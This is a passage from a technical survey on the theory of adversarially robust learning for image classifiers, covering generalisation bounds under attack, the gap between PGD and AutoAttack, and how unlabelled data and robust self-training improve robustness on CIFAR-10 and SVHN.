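| First place (2024) | 6.32 | 19.97 | 26.29 |

The TRADES network and Madry and colleagues' network have the same architecture, so comparing them is reasonably fair. TRADES lowers the boundary error by about 11 points and raises the standard risk by about 2. The network in first place is much larger and was trained on 300 million additional synthetic images, so its lead is little evidence about the choice of loss. The leaderboard doesn't list instability, but the decomposition gives a range for it. For TRADES, instability is between 31.84 and 46.92 per cent if AutoAttack found every vulnerable image.

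There is also some direct evidence against the TRADES loss. *Fundamental Novel Consistency Theory* (2025) compares it with a newer loss, ADV-COMP-SUM, on three network architectures for CIFAR-10. The newer loss gave better clean accuracy on all three, and at least 0.6 points more accuracy under AutoAttack. *Auto-ART* (2026) mentions later work which found that TRADES can cause gradient masking under some settings. In gradient masking, the network's gradients are misleading, so the attack misses vulnerable points and the network looks more stable than it is.

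Standard risk, one half of the split, is still higher for recent robust networks than for ordinary ones. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) compared the clean accuracy of the 98 robust CIFAR-10 models on RobustBench with that of ordinary classifiers. The robust models averaged 87.49 per cent, against 99.50 per cent for the best ordinary one. Part of that gap comes from differences in architecture. When Bunzel compared 96 of the robust models with ordinary networks of the same or a closely related design, all 96 were less accurate, by an average of 7.59 points.

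## Do the bounds hold when the data depend on the classifier?

The bounds hold for a classifier $h$ chosen before the data arrive. A difficulty arises when a learning algorithm uses the data to choose $h$, because the distribution $P_h$ of moved examples that turns the adversarial risk of $h$ into a standard risk changes with $h$. Uniform convergence covers all classifiers on one distribution, but here each classifier has its own.

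Testing a finished classifier avoids the problem. Suppose a company trains a network and then attacks the final version on 10,000 fresh examples. The attack map is fixed because the network is, so the examples give independent values of one for an error and zero otherwise. By Hoeffding's inequality, the observed adversarial risk is within 1.4 percentage points of the true one with 95 per cent confidence, provided that the attack finds an error wherever one exists.

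The bounds also hold for a finite hypothesis class. The argument for standard risk still applies when each classifier is evaluated under its own attack, and the margins stay the same.

That argument adds up one probability of failure per classifier, so it fails for infinite classes. The VC bound avoids this problem by counting the different labellings the class can produce on the sampled inputs. But an adversarial error at $x$ depends on how the classifier labels the points throughout $\mathcal{U}(x)$, and almost none of those points are in the sample. Two classifiers can agree on every sampled input and still make different adversarial errors there, so a small VC dimension no longer keeps the number of possible error patterns small.

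### Taking the worst case over nearby distributions

Tu, Zhang and Tao (2018), in *Theoretical Analysis of Adversarial Learning*, state this obstacle explicitly and respond by replacing the many distributions $P_h$ with a single set that contains them all. They measure how far apart two distributions are with the Wasserstein distance, which is the smallest average distance that probability has to travel to turn one into the other:

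$$W_1(P,Q)=\inf_{M}\ \mathbb{E}_{(z,z')\sim M}\big[d(z,z')\big].$$

Here $M$ ranges over all plans for moving $P$ onto $Q$, and $d$ is the distance between two examples. An adversary who can move each input by at most $\gamma$ produces a distribution within Wasserstein distance $\gamma$ of the original, whatever the classifier. Hence

$$R_{\mathcal{U}}(h;\mathcal{D})=R_{P_h}(h)\le\sup_{Q:\,W_1(\mathcal{D},Q)\le\gamma}R_Q(h).$$

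The set of distributions on the right, called a Wasserstein ball, does not depend on $h$. Statisticians already had methods for learning against the worst distribution in such a ball, and Tu and colleagues sharpen them. For a loss $f$ with values between 0 and $M$, they show that with probability at least $1-\delta$ the average loss under attack is at most

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n f(z_i)+\lambda\gamma+\frac{24\,\mathfrak{C}}{\sqrt n}+\frac{12\sqrt\pi\,\Lambda\,\mathrm{diam}(\mathcal{Z})}{\sqrt n}+M\sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

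The first term is the loss on the clean sample. The number $\lambda$ limits how fast the loss can rise as an example moves away from a sampled one. $\mathfrak{C}$ measures the richness of the class through covering numbers, which are the numbers of functions needed to approximate every member of the class to a given accuracy at all inputs. $\Lambda$ is the width of a range of multipliers used in the proof, and $\mathrm{diam}(\mathcal{Z})$ is the largest distance between two examples. When $\gamma=0$, the two terms that involve $\lambda$ and $\Lambda$ vanish, leaving an ordinary generalisation bound.

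The theorem gives no useful bound for the 0-1 loss when the class gives infinitely many different losses. Any two different 0-1 losses differ by 1 at some input, so no finite set of functions can approximate them all, and $\mathfrak{C}$ is infinite. Tu and colleagues therefore use smoother losses such as the hinge.

A second drawback comes from the ball, because it limits only the average movement. In the earlier threshold example, where inputs are uniform on $[-1,1]$ and $\gamma=0.1$, the adversary can cause errors on 10 per cent of inputs. An adversary limited only to an average movement of 0.1 can leave distant inputs alone and use all the allowed movement on those nearest the threshold. Moving all inputs within $t$ of zero across it requires an average movement of $t^2/2$, which reaches 0.1 at $t\approx0.45$. The worst-case risk in the ball is therefore about 45 per cent, more than four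 times the adversarial risk.

The bound can also be very large in high dimensions. For linear classifiers with the hinge loss, Tu and colleagues obtain a complexity term of $144\,\Lambda_w r\sqrt{d/n}$, where $\Lambda_w$ and $r$ limit the Euclidean lengths of the weights and the inputs, $d$ is the number of coordinates and $n$ is the number of examples. With both limits set to 1, 784 coordinates and 10,000 examples, this term is about 40, while the clean hinge loss cannot exceed 2. Reducing the term to 0.1 would take about 1.6 billion examples. Tu and colleagues acknowledge in their conclusion that the bounds may be loose, which they attribute to both the worst case over the ball and the use of covering numbers.

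In *Brenier Meets Adversarial Training*, Abdollahpoorrostam, Cuturi and colleagues (2026) treat the attack map as a transport map. Their adversary may move the training points any distance, with a penalty of $\lambda$ times the squared distance. (They call the resulting worst-case value the adversarial risk, but the adversarial risk defined here instead puts a hard limit on each movement.) They prove that the best attack map is cyclically monotone, which means that no reshuffling of destinations among the moved points would reduce the total squared distance. They also prove that an attack falls short of the best one by at least $\lambda$ times its wasted movement, the average squared distance that reshuffling would save.

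One of their examples shows such waste with two points. Gradient ascent moves $(-1,1)$ to $(2.17,1.98)$ and $(1,-1)$ to $(-3.96,-2.00)$, for a total squared distance of about 36.6. Swapping the two destinations gives the same moved points, and so the same loss, but reduces the total squared distance to about 28.0. The propositions are useful for checking attacks, but they compare one attack with another on the same sample. They don't bound the risk on fresh data, so they don't tighten the theorem of Tu and colleagues.

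### Transforming the classifier

Khim and Loh avoid moving the data at all. For a classifier with a real-valued score $f(x)$ and labels $\pm1$, they define the supremum transform, which is the worst score that the adversary can force:

$$\Psi f(x,y)=-y\sup_{\|v\|_p\le\gamma}(-y)f(x+v).$$

The value of $\Psi f$ is the lowest score $f$ takes in the perturbation set if the label is $+1$, and the highest if the label is $-1$. For any loss that falls as $yf(x)$ rises, the loss of $\Psi f$ on the clean example therefore equals the largest loss of $f$ under attack. The remaining question is how much richer the class of transformed functions is than the original class.

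For a linear score $w^\top x+b$ the transform has a closed form. The largest change in the score, which was $\gamma\|w\|_1$ for an $\ell_\infty$ attack, is $\gamma\|w\|_q$ in general, where $1/p+1/q=1$. Therefore

$$\Psi f(x,y)=w^\top x+b-y\gamma\|w\|_q.$$

The classifier labels an input correctly under every attack exactly when the input's score has the correct sign and an absolute value greater than $\gamma\|w\|_q$. Computing the Rademacher complexity involves multiplying the transformed scores by random signs $\sigma_i$ and summing the results. The attack adds only the term $-\gamma\|w\|_q\sum_i\sigma_iy_i$ to this sum. A sum of $n$ random signs typically has size $\sqrt n$ because most of the signs cancel. After division by $n$, the extra complexity is at most $\gamma M_q/(2\sqrt n)$, where $M_q$ is the largest allowed value of $\|w\|_q$.

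Khim and Loh's full bound, for a loss that is at most 1 and changes no faster than the score, adds the following margin to the attacked loss on the sample:

$$\frac{2M_2R}{\sqrt n}+\frac{\gamma M_q}{\sqrt n}+3\sqrt{\frac{\log(2/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

$M_2$ and $R$ limit the Euclidean lengths of the weights and the inputs. For the setting in which the complexity term of Tu and colleagues was about 40, with $\gamma=0.1$ in Euclidean distance and $\delta=0.05$, the margin is about 0.06, and the adversary accounts for 0.001 of it. The two bounds use slightly different losses, but that can't explain a gap this large, so transforming the functions is clearly the better method for linear classifiers.

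The choice of norm matters more when the adversary may change every coordinate. An $\ell_\infty$ attack corresponds to $q=1$, and a weight vector of Euclidean length 1 can have an $\ell_1$ norm as large as $\sqrt d$, which is 28 for 784 coordinates. Yin and colleagues prove that linear classifiers under $\ell_\infty$ attacks cannot avoid this dependence on dimension unless training limits the $\ell_1$ norm of the weights. They also prove that the adversarial complexity is at least as large as the ordinary complexity. *Adversarial Learning Guarantees for Linear Hypotheses and Neural Networks* (2020) extends the analysis to perturbations in any $\ell_p$ norm and characterises when the extra dimension-dependent term appears.

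This follows from a standard inequality between norms. If training keeps $\|w\|_r\le W$, the largest possible $\|w\|_q$ is $W$ when $q\ge r$ and $W d^{1/q-1/r}$ when $q<r$. So when training limits the Euclidean norm of the weights, there is no dimension factor for a Euclidean attack ($q=2$), but there is a factor of $\sqrt d$ for an $\ell_\infty$ attack ($q=1$).

This factor has a limited effect when perturbations are small. A perturbation that changes each of $d$ coordinates by $\gamma$ has Euclidean length $\gamma\sqrt d$. If that is shorter than the longest input, as it should be for a "small" perturbation, then the adversary's term in Khim and Loh's bound is less than half of the term $2M_2R/\sqrt n$, which is present even without an adversary. So for linear classifiers, an adversary may greatly increase the error on the sample but adds fairly little to the gap between sample and population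 error.

Neural networks are harder because nobody has a closed form for the worst score. Khim and Loh replace it with a pessimistic substitute, the tree transform, in which the adversary may choose a different perturbation for each path through the network. For example, let a network with one input have score $\max\{0,2x\}-\max\{0,x\}$, which equals $x$ for positive $x$, and let the true label be $+1$. At $x=0.2$ with $\gamma=0.1$, the lowest score that a real adversary can reach is 0.1, so the prediction stays correct. The tree transform lowers the input to 0.1 in the first term and raises it to 0.3 in the second, which gives $0.2-0.3=-0.1$ and counts as an error. The bound is still valid, but here it assumes the adversary can lower the score by three times as much as it really can.

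For deep networks, the complexity term also contains the product of the limits on the norms of the layers' weight matrices. With four layers and a limit of 10 each, this product is 10,000, while $\sqrt n$ for 10,000 examples is only 100. The guarantee is therefore likely to be vacuous unless training keeps the weights small. Yin and colleagues find that the adversarial complexity of networks also depends on dimension, and they prove margin bounds for a surrogate loss on networks with one hidden layer. They suggest that limiting the $\ell_1$ norms of weight matrices might improve generalisation under attack.

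### Counting adversarial errors

Surrogate losses are unnecessary if one can count adversarial errors directly. In *PAC-learning in the presence of evasion adversaries*, Cullina, Bhagoji and Mittal (2018) give each classifier a third output, $\bot$, which always counts as an error. The corrupted classifier $\tilde h$ outputs $h(x)$ if $h$ gives the same label throughout $\mathcal{U}(x)$, and $\bot$ otherwise. Its standard risk equals the adversarial risk of $h$, because it errs exactly where $h$ is wrong or changes its label within $\mathcal{U}(x)$. The adversarial VC dimension is the size of the largest set of labelled examples on which the corrupted classifiers can produce every pattern of errors.

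This number takes over the role of the ordinary VC dimension. If it equals $k$, then a learner that minimises adversarial error on the sample comes within $\alpha$ of the best adversarial risk in the class, with probability at least $1-\delta$, once it has about

$$C\,\frac{k\log(k/\alpha)+\log(1/\delta)}{\alpha^2}$$

examples, where $C$ is a universal constant.

For linear classifiers with $d$ inputs, Cullina and colleagues show that the adversarial VC dimension is $d+1$ for any bounded $\ell_p$ attack, the same as without an adversary. The proof uses the survival condition $y(w^\top x+b)>\gamma\|w\|_q$, where the weights can be rescaled to make the right-hand side 1 without changing any prediction. The left-hand side is linear in the $d+1$ parameters in $w$ and $b$, and comparing it with 1 instead of 0 does not let the class produce all error patterns on a larger set. For lines in the plane,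 the earlier margin of 0.12 with 10,000 examples therefore also applies to adversarial risk.

Other classes behave very differently. Cullina and colleagues consider the grid of points with whole-number coordinates and a class in which each classifier answers "positive" at a single point and "negative" everywhere else. Its VC dimension is 1, because no classifier answers "positive" at two points. Now let the adversary change every coordinate by up to 1, and take two examples in the plane, $(-1,1)$ and $(1,-1)$, both truly "negative". A classifier errs under attack on an example if its positive point is within reach:

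| Positive point | Error at $(-1,1)$ | Error at $(1,-1)$ |
|---|---|---|
| $(0,0)$ | yes | yes |
| $(0,1)$ | yes | no |
| $(1,0)$ | no | yes |
| $(1,1)$ | no | no |

All four patterns occur. In $d$ dimensions, the same construction gives an adversarial VC dimension of at least $d$, while the ordinary VC dimension stays at 1.

An adversary can also lower the VC dimension. If it can change one of ten features without limit, a linear classifier that uses that feature is always wrong, and the adversarial VC dimension falls from 11 to 10. In an extreme case from Montasser and colleagues, the class contains every possible classifier and the adversary can reach every input. The ordinary VC dimension is then infinite, but only the two constant classifiers are worth considering. If one of them is always right, a single example identifies it.

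The method works for two labels and requires a separate calculation of the adversarial VC dimension for each hypothesis class. Cullina and colleagues leave neural networks as an open problem. They also point out that minimising the 0-1 loss under attack is computationally impractical, so the learner in their theorem usually cannot be run.

### Attacks that do not depend on the final classifier

Viallard, Vidot and colleagues (2021), in *A PAC-Bayes Analysis of Adversarial Robustness*, weaken the adversary instead. They replace the worst perturbation of each example with a random one, drawn from a distribution that may depend on the example but not on the classifier being learned. The perturbed data therefore have the same distribution whichever classifier is learned. The averaged adversarial risk is the probability that the classifier misclassifies an example perturbed in this way. A stricter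 version draws several perturbations per example and counts an error if any of the perturbed copies is misclassified.

Their classifiers are weighted majority votes over a set of simpler classifiers, the voters. PAC-Bayesian theory bounds the error of such votes by how far the learned weights $Q$ have moved from weights $P$ chosen without the sample. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the following holds for every $Q$ at once:

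$$\bar R(Q)\le\bar R_S(Q)+\sqrt{\frac{1}{2m}\Big[\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)+\ln\frac{m+1}{\delta}\Big]}.$$

$\bar R(Q)$ is the $Q$-weighted average error of the voters on perturbed inputs, $\bar R_S(Q)$ is the same quantity on the sample, $m$ is the number of original examples, and $\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)$ is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is zero when the weights $Q$ and $P$ are equal. The majority vote errs at most twice as often as the voters do on average. With 5,000 examples and $\delta=0.05$, the square root is about 0.034 when $Q=P$. Drawing more perturbations per example does not reduce this term, because perturbations of the same example are not independent.

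These bounds are informative on real data, though the data are easy. Viallard and colleagues trained a vote of decision trees to tell handwritten ones from sevens under a gradient attack, with perturbations of Euclidean length up to about 1. A tighter form of the bound guaranteed an averaged adversarial risk of at most 6.5 per cent, and the observed value was 2.1 per cent. Some of the bounds for the stricter risk exceeded 1, mainly when the voters gave graded scores instead of plain votes.

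The guarantee covers less than it may seem to, because the perturbed test images in the experiments came from attacks on the vote with its prior weights $P$, plus a little random noise. An adversary who studies the finished vote can find more damaging perturbations. Viallard and colleagues show that the true adversarial risk is at most the averaged risk plus the total variation distance between the worst-case and the randomly perturbed data. This distance is the largest difference in the probability that the two distributions give to any event. It can be as large as 1, and the worst-case data still depend on the learned weights, which was the original obstacle.

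### A class that no restricted learner can learn

For some classes, no uniform bound can succeed. A learner is proper if it must output a member of the hypothesis class and improper if it may output any classifier. For standard risk with two labels, a proper learner can learn any class of finite VC dimension by minimising the sample error within it. Montasser and colleagues prove that there are classes of finite VC dimension that no proper learner can learn under attack.

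An example with 3,000 inputs illustrates the idea. Their perturbation sets do not overlap, and every true label is "positive". Each classifier in the class answers "positive" at all 3,000 inputs, but for exactly 1,000 of them it answers "negative" at some other point in the perturbation set. The class has one classifier for every choice of 1,000 inputs, and no two classifiers answer "negative" at the same point. Its VC dimension is therefore at most 1, because producing all four labellings of a pair of points would require two classifiers that answer "negative" at the same point.

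Suppose the data are spread evenly over 2,000 of the inputs. The classifier whose flaws are all near the other 1,000 has an adversarial risk of zero. The learner receives 1,000 examples. It can avoid every classifier with a flaw near an input it has seen, but the 1,000 flaws of the classifier it picks must then be near unseen inputs. At least half of the unseen inputs belong to the distribution, and the sample doesn't show which. Averaged over the possible distributions, at least 500 of the flaws are near inputs that occur, so the expected adversarial risk is at least $500/2{,}000$, or one quarter.

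Montasser and colleagues prove that for every sample size there is a class of this kind, with VC dimension at most 1, and a distribution on which a given proper learner has at least a 1 in 7 chance of an adversarial risk above 1/8. They then combine these classes into a single class, still with VC dimension at most 1, that no proper learner can robustly learn with any amount of data. *Theoretical Foundations of Adversarially Robust Learning* (2023), which restates the result, notes that all earlier guarantees known to its author relied on uniform convergence. Such guarantees cannot show that the combined class is robustly learnable, because they would imply that a proper learner can learn it.

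An improper learner has no trouble with the 3,000 inputs. It answers "positive" everywhere, which no member of the class does. Montasser and colleagues show that something similar is possible for every class of finite VC dimension and every adversary. When some member of the class has zero adversarial risk, their learner works as follows:

1. It takes small subsets of the training sample and, for each, finds a member of the class that is right at every perturbation of every example in the subset.
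2. It expands the sample to include all perturbations of all training examples. The classifiers from the first step can give only finitely many different patterns of answers there, so one representative of each pattern is enough.
3. It uses boosting, a method that repeatedly adds a classifier to correct the remaining mistakes, until a majority vote is right at every perturbation of every training example.

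This vote can be reconstructed from a small part of the sample, so the remaining examples act much like a fresh test set. The proof that the vote generalises uses this fact instead of uniform convergence.

The number of examples needed grows with the VC dimension multiplied by the dual VC dimension, which is the VC dimension with the roles of inputs and classifiers swapped. For linear classifiers the two are of the same order, but in general the dual dimension can be exponentially larger. If the VC dimension is 10, the only general guarantee is that the dual dimension is below 2,048. Viallard and colleagues add that considering every perturbation of every example is intractable in practice.

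The distinction matters even for real images, which have finitely many perturbations. If an adversary can shift each of the 3,072 colour values in a CIFAR-10 image by up to 8 steps either way, the image has up to $17^{3072}$ variants, a number with about 3,800 digits. An earlier guarantee by Attias, Kontorovich and Mansour, which also covers proper learning, requires a number of examples roughly proportional to this count. The improper learner needs a number that grows roughly with the logarithm of the count, which is about 8,700. Montasser and colleagues did not know whether a proper learner could match this.

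The exact decomposition of adversarial risk still holds, because it concerns one classifier on one distribution. In the example with 3,000 inputs, every classifier has a standard risk of zero, so its adversarial risk equals its instability, as the decomposition requires. But a single sample cannot be used to estimate instability for all the classifiers at once. For any sample of 1,000, some classifiers are stable at every sampled input but unstable at up to half of the inputs that will occur later. If the learner commits to one of these classifiers, testing it on fresh inputs will reveal the instability.

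### When the attack is too weak

A fresh test set solves the statistical problem only if the tester can find the classifier's flaws. As the example with 1,000 test points showed, an attack that misses some flaws can put the supposed upper bound below the true adversarial risk. As defined by Viallard and colleagues, the risk from sampled perturbations is always at or below the true adversarial risk, and drawing more perturbations can raise it but never lower it. Adding test inputs doesn't close this gap, because it only gives a more precise estimate of the instability the attack can find.

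The results of Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues on CIFAR-10 show the size of the effect. They attacked the same networks with projected gradient descent (PGD), a common gradient attack, and with the stronger AutoAttack, allowing a Euclidean change of 0.5:

| Training method | Accuracy under PGD (%) | Accuracy under AutoAttack (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 14.76 | 0.20 |
| Standard adversarial training | 53.37 | 50.26 |
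| Attack map from an unconstrained network | 50.34 | 44.27 |
| Attack map from a cyclically monotone network | 58.11 | 57.71 |

The ordinary network keeps nearly 15 per cent accuracy under PGD but almost none under AutoAttack, so PGD overestimates its robustness. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues argue that the close agreement between the two attacks in the last row certifies that the gain in robustness is genuine. This agreement is good evidence against the particular failures that AutoAttack was designed to expose, but it is not a mathematical certificate, because both attacks could miss the same points.

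In the digit experiments, Viallard and colleagues report an averaged adversarial risk of 26.3 per cent for a vote trained without any defence, but an adversarial risk, measured with PGD, of only 24.5 per cent. An average over permitted perturbations cannot exceed the worst case, so either PGD missed some errors or the added noise pushed some images slightly outside the permitted set.

A weak attack also harms training. For losses that are convex in the model's parameters, Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues bound how far a trained model is from the best one by the sum of two terms. The first shrinks as the number of training steps grows. The second is the average shortfall of the attacks used in training, which longer training does not remove.

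Certified methods reverse the direction of the error if the tester counts every input without a proof of stability as unstable, because they can then overcount unstable inputs. For linear classifiers the proof is exact and takes almost no computation, since it only requires checking whether the absolute value of the score exceeds $\gamma\|w\|_q$. For deep networks, Viallard and colleagues note that verification scales poorly and relies on over-approximation, which means checking a larger set of outputs than the network can produce. The tree transform also over-approximates when it counts an error at $x=0.2$, where no permitted attack succeeds.

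An attack and a certified method together give lower and upper bounds on the true value. For the small verifiable network on RobustBench, these bounds were within 0.4 points of each other. Settling any inputs that neither method resolves would take a stronger attack or a sharper proof, and labelling them would not help.

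## Can unlabelled data replace labels in robust learning?

Unlabelled data can replace most of the labels needed for robust learning, but the learner still needs about as many inputs. This is because adversarial risk is at most standard risk plus instability, and only standard risk depends on the true labels. A learner can therefore use a small labelled sample to become accurate and a large unlabelled one to become stable. Four research groups independently published versions of this idea in 2019.

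### A bound with one label-free term

Zhai, Cai and colleagues state the idea as a theorem in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data*. For any classifier $h$ in the class $\mathcal{H}$, with probability at least $1-\delta$ over a labelled sample $S$ of $n$ examples,

$$R_{\mathcal{U}}(h;\mathcal{D})\le I_{\mathcal{U}}(h;\mathcal{D})+\hat R_S(h)+\mathfrak{R}_S(\mathcal{H})+3\sqrt{\frac{\log(2/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

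The first term on the right is the instability of $h$. The other three are the error on the labelled sample, the Rademacher complexity of the class, and an allowance for an unlucky sample. Together, these three form an ordinary generalisation bound on standard risk. The allowance is about 0.04 with 10,000 labelled examples and $\delta=0.05$.

The instability in the theorem is an average over the whole distribution, but a learner can only measure it on a finite unlabelled sample $T$ of $m$ inputs. For a classifier chosen before seeing $T$, Hoeffding's inequality bounds the difference between the two averages with high probability. If training selects a classifier because it looks stable on $T$, the argument again requires uniform convergence, this time for instability.

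Unlabelled inputs can be used to bound the instability of $h$ by treating it as a standard risk. Let $s_h(x)$ be "unstable" if $h$ changes its label somewhere in $\mathcal{U}(x)$ and "stable" otherwise, and attach the label "stable" to every input. The standard risk of $s_h$ on these data is the instability of $h$, so the VC bound from the survey by Redko and colleagues applies, with $m$ inputs and the VC dimension $v$ of the functions $s_h$. With high probability, the instability of every $h$ in the class is then at most the fraction of $T$ at which $h$ is unstable plus the margin in that bound. For linear classifiers, the unstable inputs lie between two parallel hyperplanes, and $v$ grows only in proportion to the number of coordinates. For the class of Cullina and colleagues in which each classifier labels one grid point positive, $v$ is at least the number of dimensions, although the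 ordinary VC dimension is 1. For the class that no proper learner can robustly learn, $v$ must be infinite, since a finite value would give a proper learner a guarantee.

Zhai and colleagues suggest that unlabelled data can mitigate such failures of uniform convergence. The earlier example with 3,000 inputs partly supports this. The learner had difficulty there because it did not know which 2,000 inputs occur, not because it lacked labels, since every true label is "positive". Unlabelled data can reveal which inputs occur. Seeing all 2,000 takes about 16,400 random draws on average, after which the learner can pick the classifier whose flaws are all near the other 1,000.

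### One label in a Gaussian model

*Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) gives a simple model in which robust learning needs many more examples than standard learning. The label $y$ is $1$ or $-1$ with equal probability. The input is $y\theta^*$ plus independent Gaussian noise in each of $d$ coordinates, with standard deviation $\sigma$ proportional to $d^{1/4}$. The vector $\theta^*$ has length $\sqrt d$, so its coordinates have a typical size of 1. The adversary may change each coordinate by up to $\gamma$.

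A linear classifier with weights $w=yx$ needs only one labelled example to achieve a low standard risk. With $d=10{,}000$, every coordinate of $\theta^*$ equal to $1$ or $-1$, and $\sigma=5$, the score $w^\top x$ has an average size of about 10,000 and a standard deviation of about 2,550, so the standard risk is below 0.01 per cent. But an adversary with $\gamma=0.3$ can move the score by $0.3\|w\|_1$, or about 12,200, which gives an adversarial risk of about 80 per cent. Most of $\|w\|_1$ comes from noise in the training example, which hardly affects the average score but which the adversary can exploit in every coordinate.

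Averaging $yx$ over several examples reduces the noise. Four labelled examples bring the adversarial risk below 1 per cent, so the gap in sample size is small at this dimension. The gap grows with the square root of the dimension. With 100 million coordinates and $\sigma=50$, one labelled example still gives a low standard risk, but it takes about 170 to bring the adversarial risk below 1 per cent.

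Schmidt and colleagues prove that no learning algorithm can avoid this growth. If $\theta^*$ is itself random, every algorithm has an expected adversarial risk of at least $\frac12(1-\frac1d)$ when

$$n\le c\,\frac{\gamma^2\sqrt d}{\log d},$$

where $c$ is a constant. This is barely better than guessing.

Zhai and colleagues show that one label is enough for robust learning too if the learner also has a number of unlabelled inputs of order $d$. Their algorithm has three steps:

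1. It finds the unit vector $v$ that maximises $\sum_i(v^\top x_i)^2$ over the unlabelled inputs. The two classes are centred at $\theta^*$ and $-\theta^*$, so the inputs vary most along the line through these centres. Squaring removes the sign, so the step needs no labels.
2. It uses the labelled example to decide which end of the line is "positive", and replaces $v$ with $-v$ if $v$ misclassifies that example.
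3. It classifies new inputs by the sign of $v^\top x$.

For large $d$ and $\gamma\le\frac12$, the adversarial risk is at most 1 per cent with high probability. Once $v$ is close to the right direction, the average score has magnitude close to $\sqrt d$. The adversary can change the score by at most $\gamma\sqrt d$, because a unit vector has an $\ell_1$ norm of at most $\sqrt d$. The remaining margin is much larger than the noise in the score, which grows only as $d^{1/4}$.

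The lower bound still applies to the total number of examples, since a learner with labels can always ignore them. The result also relies on the model's structure, in which the direction of greatest variation separates the classes. If the labels depended on another direction, the algorithm would find the wrong one.

The problem can be solved with fewer than order $d$ unlabelled inputs. *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?* (Uesato, Alayrac and colleagues, 2019) uses one labelled example to build a first classifier, labels the unlabelled inputs with it, and averages the products of pseudo-label and input. This method needs only order $\gamma^2\sqrt d$ unlabelled inputs besides the labelled example, which matches the best supervised algorithm up to a constant. *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness* (Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2019) proves a similar result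 for the same procedure, known as self-training. Its guarantee needs 72 times as many inputs as its guarantee for fully labelled data, a factor that does not grow with the dimension.

Self-training works in the Gaussian model even with a poor labeller. The proof by Carmon and colleagues needs only about 58 per cent of the pseudo-labels to be correct. Wrong pseudo-labels shorten the averaged weight vector but barely change its direction, and its length does not affect a linear classifier's predictions. With 42 per cent of the pseudo-labels wrong, the labeller inequality alone cannot guarantee an adversarial risk below 42 per cent, but the Gaussian structure brings the risk down to 0.1 per cent. Outside this model, a guarantee that self-training improves on its labeller needs other assumptions, such as expansion, a condition on how the inputs of each class connect to one another.

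Self-training needs more unlabelled inputs when some of them are irrelevant. If only a fraction $\alpha$ of the inputs contain any signal, the learner needs $1/\alpha$ times as many relevant inputs, and therefore $1/\alpha^2$ times as many inputs in total. For example, when half of the inputs are irrelevant, it needs four times as many.

### Penalising instability or fixing the pseudo-labels

Two training methods apply these ideas to neural networks. One, by Zhai and colleagues, adds a penalty for instability on the unlabelled inputs. It takes the network's current prediction at each unlabelled $x$ as the label, searches for a perturbed point where the loss against this label is high, and trains the network on that point. The labels therefore change during training. A constant classifier has zero instability, which may explain why training had trouble converging when the penalty's weight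 exceeded 0.5.

The other method fixes the pseudo-labels in advance. Carmon and colleagues call it robust self-training:

1. Train a network on the labelled data in the ordinary way, without attacks.
2. Use it to label the unlabelled inputs.
3. Train a new network on both sets with a robust loss, for which they use TRADES.

Uesato and colleagues propose nearly the same procedure, with the adversarial training of Madry and colleagues in the last step. The labeller inequality explains the design. Step 1 reduces the labeller's standard risk, and step 3 reduces the new network's adversarial risk against the pseudo-labels. The labeller need not be robust, so there is no reason to reduce its accuracy by training it against attacks.

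To test how much labels matter, all three groups removed the labels from part of a labelled dataset and compared the results with training on the true labels. The table gives accuracy under attack, in per cent. The last column gives the share of the gain from extra labelled data that the unlabelled inputs achieved. SVHN consists of photographs of house numbers.

| Data | Labelled part only | With unlabelled inputs | With all true labels | Share of gain |
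|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 10,000 labelled and 40,000 unlabelled (Zhai and colleagues) | 37.5 | 42.5 | 50.0 | 40 |
| CIFAR-10, 4,000 and 32,000 (Uesato and colleagues) | 32.5 | 54.1 | 55.5 | 94 |
| SVHN, 1,000 and 60,000 (Uesato and colleagues) | 66.0 | 84.4 | 86.2 | 91 |
| SVHN, 73,000 and 531,000 (Carmon and colleagues) | 75.3 | 86.0 | 86.4 | 96 |

Uesato and colleagues report shares of 97.6 and 97.9 per cent, but these match the ratios of the accuracies (54.1 to 55.5, for example), not of the gains. Their results in the table combine both methods. When they tested the methods separately with many unlabelled inputs, fixed pseudo-labels did clearly better than the other method on CIFAR-10 and about equally well on SVHN. Carmon and colleagues also found robust self-training 3 to 6 points more accurate than a penalty on instability. The groups used different attacks, all weaker than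 AutoAttack, so comparisons within a row are safer than comparisons between rows.

A direct penalty also depends on a strong attack during training. When Zhai and colleagues replaced their seven-step training attack with a single-step one, the network trained with 10,000 labels had 78.6 per cent accuracy on clean inputs but only 2.3 per cent under attack.

Uesato and colleagues also varied the quality of the pseudo-labels. Accuracy under attack stayed roughly flat as the labeller's error rate rose from 7 to 23 per cent. Even at 48 per cent, the network was 6.3 points more accurate than the best one trained on only the labelled data. But with ordinary training, each extra point of labeller error reduced clean accuracy by about 0.8 points. They conclude that unlabelled data mainly help the network generalise its stability, for which wrong but consistent labels work nearly as well as correct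 ones.

#### Adding new images in 2019

Both groups then added new images from 80 Million Tiny Images to the full CIFAR-10 training set. The collection was gathered through web searches, and CIFAR-10 is a hand-labelled subset of it. Carmon and colleagues selected 500,000 images with a classifier trained to recognise CIFAR-10's ten categories and an eleventh for everything else. Their network reached 62.5 per cent accuracy under the strongest attack they tried and 89.7 per cent on clean images, compared with 55.4 and 84.9 per cent for TRADES. Ordinary self-training on the same images gave 96.4 per cent accuracy on clean images and zero under attack, so the gain requires robust training as well as more data. Certified accuracy, which no attack can reduce, rose from 58.6 to 63.8 per cent for changes of up to 2/255 per colour value, on a scale from 0 to 1.

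The classifier that selected the new images had learned from labelled ones, so the new images carried some label information. But the method did not need labels for the full training set. With 8,000 labelled images and the 500,000 unlabelled ones, it was already more robust than fully supervised training on 50,000 labelled images.

Uesato and colleagues had more trouble with these images. On the TRADES architecture, adding 200,000 of them raised accuracy by 5.1 points under a 20-step attack, but by only 0.8 points under a stronger one. Adding 500,000 gave lower accuracy than adding 200,000 under both attacks, and 3.6 points less than TRADES under the stronger one. They attribute the decline to images outside the ten categories. Their best result, 56.3 per cent under the stronger attack, came from a much deeper network and 200,000 images. The smaller networks could not fit the enlarged training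 set well, so part of the benefit of more data appears only in larger models.

### A guarantee for any hypothesis class

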